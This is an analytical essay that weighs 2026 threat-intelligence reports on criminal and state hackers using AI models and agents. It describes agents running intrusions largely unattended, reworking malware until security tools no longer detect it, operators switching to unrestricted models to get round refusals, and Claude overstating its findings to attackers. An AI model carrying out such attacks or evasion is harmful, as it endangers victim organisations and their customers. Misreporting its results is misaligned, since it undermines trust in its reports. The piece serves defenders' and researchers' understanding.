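Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) takes the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have "moved on to more operationally significant uses". These figures don't support so strong a conclusion. If the change is relative, more than nine-tenths of the earlier phishing activity remained in the second half.

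### What a provider's bans leave out

Attackers are much more likely to be banned for some stages than for others. A request for malware is often recognisable from its text, but a question about think tanks or a paragraph to translate usually isn't recognisable as part of an attack. Attackers who used Claude only for background study or polishing emails could have kept their accounts, and even if Anthropic banned them, a few short chats might not have contained enough detail to classify. The study therefore probably undercounts reconnaissance and translation relative to malware development, though it can't show by how much because nobody knows how many such users Anthropic missed.

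Because the selection favours busier accounts, the median of 16 techniques is likely to be higher than the median for everyone who misuses Claude. Coding agents tend to leave long records of what they did, which may be one reason Claude Code appears in so many of the accounts.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, thinks the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because they may choose another provider or an open-source model to avoid monitoring. This could affect the later stages most. An attacker might be willing to use Anthropic's model to fix some code but switch to a local model before entering a victim's network, which would partly explain the low figure for lateral movement.

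A study of accounts banned for misuse may well also leave out attackers who use stolen AI access keys, because the accounts behind those keys belong to legitimate customers. In the ShinyHunters cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks, including to break into a French retail chain. Anthropic discovered this, so providers can detect at least some use of stolen keys.

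The figures are also getting old. The study ended in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and today's public models are more capable than the ones these people used. Anthropic has since used the findings to improve its detection and has begun automatically blocking some requests to its strongest models, including requests for ransomware. A later count might therefore show less malware development among Anthropic's users even if just as many people wanted to do it.

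Finally, the counts don't measure uplift, which Anthropic looks for in an attack's speed, scale and depth. Suppose the gang attacking the furniture manufacturer asks a model for help with its ransomware thirty times, when it could have bought finished ransomware from another criminal. It then asks once how to reach the server with the customer records, which nobody in the gang knows how to do. That one answer could matter more than the other thirty, but the ransomware help would rank higher in a count of requests.

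### Logs from attackers' own machines

Cisco Talos has evidence that avoids some of these limits. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a collection of prompt logs, records of what users typed, from attackers' own computers. Coding tools save such logs on the machines where they run. Biasini told Axios that the attackers had exposed theirs online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

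The logs come from several companies' tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini, so Talos could see activity that no single provider could. In one case, an actor abandoned a restricted model and completed the task with an unrestricted one. The first model's provider might have recorded only a failed attempt. Axios reported that some actors also seemed to be using compromised company accounts and access tokens.

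Biasini sorts the activity by purpose instead of by stage. Some people used AI to write malicious software and others to expand criminal operations. Many used it for vulnerability research, including for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws), so not everyone in the logs was an attacker.

The published numbers describe individual cases:

- A French-speaking hacker used an AI tool to turn public information about React2Shell, a critical software flaw, into a system for stealing credentials. The hacker scanned 9,180 internet-connected machines and took credentials and source code from 54 systems.
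- The operator of a service for flooding websites with traffic controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, according to CyberExperts (2026).

Only about 0.6% of the scanned machines yielded data, but the scanning was automatic, so it still led to 54 thefts. Talos considers this hacker a novice or intermediate developer. The case is better evidence of harm than most of Anthropic's counts because it shows what the hacker took as well as what the hacker asked for.

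These cases can't confirm or correct Anthropic's percentages. Biasini chose them to show the breadth of the activity, and Talos could collect logs only from people careless enough to expose them. Those people may be less skilled than average, though Talos found some very capable users among them.

Unlike Guru and colleagues, Biasini of Talos concludes that an actor's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices made tools that technically worked but had limited functions, and struggled to improve them. Experienced users got much more sophisticated results, including help with finding zero-days.

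The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the companies measured different things. Talos looked at the quality of what people built, whereas Anthropic's score also rises with bad intentions and potential damage. A beginner with a crude tool and a reckless plan could get a high score and still achieve little. Talos also describes novices who can build a tool but don't get much further, which fits Anthropic's data, where malware development is common and lateral movement is rare. The Talos logs are more direct evidence of whether skill still matters, although they provide no correlation to compare with 0.28.

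### How the counts compare with real breaches

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Almost a hundred organisations, including incident responders, police forces and insurance brokers, contributed data. These figures show how often attackers used a method successfully, but not whether a language model helped them.

Verizon relied on the 793 accounts from Anthropic for its data on attackers' use of AI, so its median of 15 techniques per account does not independently support the median of 16 that Guru and colleagues found. The comparison with the breaches is more useful.

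| Way of getting in | Share of AI-assisted initial access observations (Anthropic's data) | Share of breaches (Verizon's data) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 44% | 16% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 32% | 31% |

People who used Claude for initial access used it most often for phishing, but phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon had also found a year earlier that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Together, these findings suggest that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, even if it helps less experienced groups write better English.

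That reading is reasonable, but phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure its success rate. If breaches from phishing and from every other method had grown at the same pace, phishing's share would have stayed the same. Verizon's analysis also leaves out fraud against individuals, where fluent messages could matter more. The steady share is good evidence against a dramatic change in phishing's importance to company breaches, but it provides little evidence about whether each email works better.

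Exploiting vulnerabilities became the most common way for attackers to get in, rising from 20% of breaches to 31% in a year. Verizon is concerned that attackers using AI were also interested in this method. AI may have contributed to the rise, and so may slower patching. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix.

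To see whether people were using Claude for unusual methods, Verizon also counted how many known malicious programs or hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none, so most people were asking for help with techniques that other attackers had already used many times.

This test couldn't have found a completely new technique, because Anthropic had already fitted everything to MITRE's list. Verizon acknowledges this and warns that its conclusions might soon be out of date. But Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, also found that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of 2026 added to attackers' existing methods instead of replacing them.

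Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, but the whole Impact tactic, which includes locking a victim's files, made up only 2.8% of the observations in Anthropic's study. Criminals who already have working ransomware may have little reason to ask a model about it.

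## Work inside a compromised network and agents that run several stages

Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned used Claude for lateral movement, but those that did scored well above average for risk. Lateral movement is one kind of post-compromise use, meaning any use of a model after an attacker has gained entry. Other kinds include exploring the network, gaining more permissions, finding and removing data, and demanding money. An attacker can ask a chatbot for advice on these tasks or have an agent carry them out. In 2026, a growing number of reports described agents that did several in a row.

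### The model as a research assistant

In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that attackers who have broken into a network typically use a model as an "on-demand research assistant". Suppose the gang has taken over the clerk's computer at the furniture manufacturer and doesn't know the network. A model could summarise settings, logs and folders, explain software the gang doesn't recognise, and suggest which machines are worth reaching. If an attempt to gain more permissions fails, the model could help interpret the error message.

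Once the gang has found the company's files, a model could turn a vague aim such as "financial records" into specific searches and summarise thousands of emails. It could also pick out the most valuable material, so the gang copies less and is less likely to set off an alarm. The uses Microsoft lists for extortion include working out how much to demand, finding the documents that would put most pressure on the victim, drafting the ransom note, and running chatbots that handle the conversation with the victim.

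Microsoft thought these uses of models sped up existing work without introducing fundamentally new behaviour. In lateral movement, for example, models helped attackers choose a route and solve problems but didn't carry out the movement. Microsoft doesn't report how long the work took, so readers can't tell how much faster it became.

Saving time probably matters more here than in most other stages, because an intruder who spends an extra day reading manuals inside a network gives defenders another day to notice, a risk that writing malware at home doesn't carry. Sorting stolen data can also make it more valuable. A criminal who has copied half a million emails in a language they can't read has little to threaten anyone with until they know what the emails contain.

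### Advising, executing and orchestrating

A research assistant only advises. Anthropic distinguishes this from cases in which the model carries out the attack or coordinates it.

| Role | What the model does | In the attack on the furniture manufacturer | Who chooses the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising | Answers questions | Explains which server probably holds the customer records | A gang member, who also does the work |
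| Executing | Carries out a step that a person has set | Searches that server when told to | A gang member |
| Orchestrating | Plans and coordinates steps towards a goal | Decides where to look for the records, gives tasks to other agents and acts on what they find | The model |

These roles describe who does the work, so any of them can occur at any stage. One operation can also combine roles. For example, a model might orchestrate reconnaissance but only advise on the ransom.

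A model may plan a whole attack and still need a person's permission before breaking in. Ordinary software can also do some of the coordinating. In its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic describes Claude both as the system that divided up the work and as the engine inside a larger program that tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase.

### Four cases

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases below, and Google disclosed the fourth. "GTG", short for Generative Threat Group, is Anthropic's prefix for actors it has seen misusing AI.

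| Case | Targets | What people did | What the models did | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group (November 2025) | About 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | An estimated 80–90% of the tactical work | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage (September 2026) | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Directed the intrusions and adjusted the agents' workflows | Work at every stage of the attack | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data |
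| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (September 2026) | Whatever they could get into, including an airline, an energy company and software providers | Set general goals | Most of the work inside some networks | More than a terabyte of data from one victim |
| A Russian-speaking actor (November 2026) | Mainly French media, entertainment and education websites | Set up the system | Found flaws, wrote exploits and used them | Stolen data from an undisclosed number of victims |

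### GTG-1002 and its critics

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning its accounts. The group's operators picked a target, and Claude Code then worked largely by itself. The operators still decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into the network, and which data to take.

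Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives two examples of how the time was split between Claude and a human operator. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was therefore roughly 1% to 14%.

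Anthropic based its overall estimate of 80–90% on the volume and pace of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it turned the evidence into a percentage, or whether the human share includes the time spent building the system. The percentage is also a poor guide to who made the important decisions, because the person who took two minutes to approve a break-in decided whether it would happen.

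Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers, and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the roughly 30 targets apparently had no confirmed break-in, though Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude's errors were the reason.

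Several security researchers doubted the report. They most often complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on a University of Melbourne website, notes that reports on intrusions usually include these indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things", according to CyberScoop. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that others questioned how autonomous the operation was.

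Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate, were manipulating him. Anthropic benefits if people believe its models are powerful, and LeCun worked for a competitor, but neither fact helps to establish what GTG-1002 did.

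The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders largely have to take Anthropic's word that the break-ins happened. But publishing them wouldn't have settled the argument about autonomy. An IP address can help show that an intruder was in a network, but not whether a person or a model chose the intruder's next step. The best evidence of who or what chose it is in Anthropic's logs.

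Anthropic and Beaumont largely agree about the techniques but disagree about whether the group's combination of familiar techniques is important. Anthropic had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security tools, and argued that this made the case more worrying because other groups could assemble something similar. CyberScoop also found people in the field who thought the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking.

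Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for both GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates. That resolves the complaint for those cases but doesn't make the 2025 campaign any easier to check.

### Spies and extortionists in 2026

The next two cases, like the others in Anthropic's September 2026 report, are notable rather than typical examples of misuse. GTG-20006 matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. It was especially interested in Ukraine and military drones. According to Anthropic, the group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

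CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure covers organisations the group targeted, including some that may have appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, so the number of successful break-ins could be much lower.

Inside victims' networks, Claude mostly carried out the operators' instructions by running commands, collecting credentials and moving between machines. The group's agents had more freedom when maintaining its malware. They checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, reworked it until those products no longer did. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the workflows.

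Anthropic argues that such a cycle could, "at least in theory", let attackers recover faster than defenders can develop new ways to detect them, but it doesn't say how long either would take. Anthropic mentions no errors by Claude in this case. The newer models may have made fewer, or Anthropic may have left them out.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates worked much faster and chose their victims less carefully. In one case, they used a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work.

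These operators often gave the model a general goal, such as getting data out of a system, and let it explore, write and run scripts, and try again until it succeeded. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking" and says the operators often may not have understood the victim's systems. If so, the model gave them knowledge as well as saving them time, which would be substantial uplift. But ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic can't show what the same people would have managed without Claude.

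Most of the failures Anthropic describes were human errors. The French-speaking operator behind the credential pipeline exposed a server's address and several sets of credentials, and uploaded something to a public website from inside a victim's systems. An agent that does the technical work well doesn't necessarily protect its user from such carelessness.

Some of the results also depend on claims by the criminals, who have a reason to exaggerate because they are extorting their victims. The affiliates claimed that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic doesn't say that it confirmed this.

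### How much of Google's November case was automatic?

Google found the fourth case on a server the attackers had left exposed. The server held the attack system, which Google calls exploit_agent, and data stolen from victims. The evidence came from the attackers' side, as with the Mexican breach. The system used several companies' models as well as models running locally, so no single provider could have seen all of its work.

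Otto reports that Google based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code and named no group or state. The comments are evidence of the language the developers used, but someone else may have run the code.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the attacker had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Those steps go only as far as Initial Access. Otto describes Google's finding more broadly, as an attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The server also held scripts for work inside a victim's network, but neither Otto nor Riley reports whether the system ran them without a person.

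People also built the system, installed it and gave it access to the models before the attack began. The concentration on French websites suggests that somebody chose the targets too, though it could reflect which vulnerable sites the system happened to find.

It is also unclear how successful the system was. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google didn't disclose the number of victims and that some AI-generated exploits failed. The stolen data suggests that at least some attacks succeeded. A low success rate may not matter much to an operator like this one, because the system can move on to the next website with little effort.

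Errors were a much greater risk for GTG-1002 because it wanted access to particular organisations, and a false finding could waste its effort or expose it. That may be why the first attack reported as fully automatic was a broad one against ordinary websites, while people kept control of the two espionage operations.

It is hard to say whether GTG-1002 or exploit_agent was more autonomous. GTG-1002's agents worked through more stages, including lateral movement and data theft, but people approved the main steps. Nobody had to approve exploit_agent's attacks, but the clearest evidence of its autonomy covers a shorter part of the intrusion.

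Other attackers have combined agents with manual work. Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking actor whose agent looked for targets and started attacks by itself, while the actor also exploited flaws by hand. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed impact to the manual attacks, so an agent's ability to attack without help doesn't necessarily mean that it succeeds.

### Does a list of stages miss what matters?

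GTG-1002 would qualify for four labels on the 2024 list: reconnaissance, scripting, vulnerability research and payload crafting. Charcoal Typhoon also received four labels, from Microsoft, for what the company called limited exploration of LLMs. From the labels alone, the two groups would look about equally dependent on AI.

Guru and colleagues make a similar argument about the much more detailed MITRE framework:

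1. A list of techniques records what kinds of action an attack involved.
2. GTG-1002's list looks ordinary. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.
3. GTG-1002 nevertheless got the maximum risk score of 100.
4. The difference was that its agents linked the techniques into one operation and decided what to do next, which the list doesn't record.

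The score supports this conclusion less than it appears to. Nearly two-thirds of the points depend on the attackers and the consequences. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would score highly on both even if people had chosen every step. The total therefore can't show that orchestration made GTG-1002 so dangerous.

The second step of the argument also relies only on the number of techniques, but which techniques an attacker used is more informative. GTG-1002's included lateral movement, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some signs of its use of agents appear in its techniques, so an analyst who read the list would have had reason to worry.

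Even a careful reading would miss the speed and scale of an attack. Two gangs could use the same techniques against the furniture manufacturer. One might have an experienced hacker who works by hand for three weeks, while the other has agents that finish overnight and attack 50 other companies at the same time. Their lists of techniques would be identical, but the manufacturer would have far less time to respond to the second gang, and the police would have many more victims to deal with.

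A useful category for language-model agents would have to separate their decision-making from ordinary automation. Self-spreading computer worms were breaking into machines without human direction long before language models existed, but a conventional worm follows rules that its author wrote in advance. An agent can read an unfamiliar system, change its plan and try something its operator didn't specify.

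A limited version of the argument is therefore right. Lists of techniques describe what happened in an attack reasonably well, but they leave out who or what made the decisions, how quickly, and against how many targets at once.

### The proposal for new categories

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour. The behaviours they list as missing include running a whole attack through agents, changing course based on what the agents find, and choosing targets without human involvement. GTG-1002 showed only some of these, because its human operators chose the targets.

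A cross-cutting category would apply across stages instead of adding a new one. For example, an analyst might record that an intruder moved from the clerk's computer to a server, and add that a model had chosen the server. The analyst would still classify the move under the existing technique, so cases recorded before and after the category was added would remain comparable.

Evidence for the extra label is hard to find, because an incident responder may be unable to tell whether a very fast intruder is an agent or a conventional program. Analysts would also have to decide how much independence counts as autonomy. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps, so analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to call the operation autonomous.

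Guru and colleagues don't say whether MITRE supports the proposal. Anthropic was still discussing changes with MITRE in June 2026. MITRE showed it was willing to expand its coverage when it added further AI techniques in October, but a new technique describes one more kind of action and doesn't by itself record who directed the others. Anthropic is also developing its own ways to detect behaviour that doesn't fit MITRE's categories, including attacks in which a model carries out many steps or decides to change course.

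### From "not yet observed at scale" to unattended attacks

The reports from 2026 seem to describe a very rapid change.

| Date | Source | What it reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Google | Attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents for malware and tool development |
| March | Microsoft | Early experiments with agents, "not yet observed at scale" |
| May | Google Threat Intelligence Group | A shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models |
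| September | Townsend, on Google's findings | Criminals planned, built and ran a mass credential theft in under six hours with a coding chatbot and agent instructions |
| September | Anthropic | The approach used in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of actor it investigated |
| November | Google Threat Intelligence Group | The first attack it had found that was fully automatic |

Part of the change comes from who was reporting and what they could see. Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 in November 2025, months before Google and Microsoft described agents as an early interest or an experiment. These accounts can all be true, because one campaign against about 30 targets isn't large-scale use across all attackers. Microsoft didn't define "at scale", so there is no way to say exactly when attackers passed that point.

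Google's September and November reports are easier to compare because they come from the same team. Only the November report includes a fully autonomous attack on real targets. That attack may have begun before Google found the server, so Google's knowledge probably changed more suddenly than the attackers' behavior did.

There are also good reasons to think the change was real. In March, Microsoft attributed the limited use of agents to unreliable models and operational risk, and models have improved considerably since then. Anthropic says publicly available systems now provide much of what GTG-1002's operators had to assemble themselves. Google saw attackers use such systems for individual steps of live intrusions, including one against a US aerospace organisation.

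This is still not evidence that most attackers have handed their work over to agents, because Anthropic selected its cases and Google described only one fully automatic system. John Hultquist of Google told Matthews that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

### Fast attacks that leave many traces

Agents that attack without restraint tend to be conspicuous because they try many things in quick succession, including things a careful intruder would avoid, and each attempt can leave a record. Google found that this made the current systems easier to detect. Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise found that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. GTG-1002's sustained attack also eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

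Traces are only useful if someone acts on them in time. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise found that the attackers went from an initial foothold to a domain administrator's permissions within minutes. Those permissions give control over much of a company's network. Vanderlee says that agents now reach their objectives in "seconds and minutes". If the furniture manufacturer's security staff read their alerts each morning, they might not see the detailed record of a 2 a.m. attack until hours after it ended.

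Defenders therefore need some responses that don't wait for a person, such as disconnecting a computer or suspending an account when its behaviour looks dangerous. Hultquist also expects security teams to rely more on automated defences. A false alarm could then lock the invoice clerk out on a busy day. A company can reduce that risk by limiting automatic responses to behaviour that employees rarely have a reason for, such as one account trying to reach dozens of machines within a minute.

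Google expects attackers' systems to become harder to detect as the technology improves, and an operator could already have agents work more slowly to attract less attention. That would sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents useful, but a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year may be more willing to accept this than a criminal who needs only an hour.
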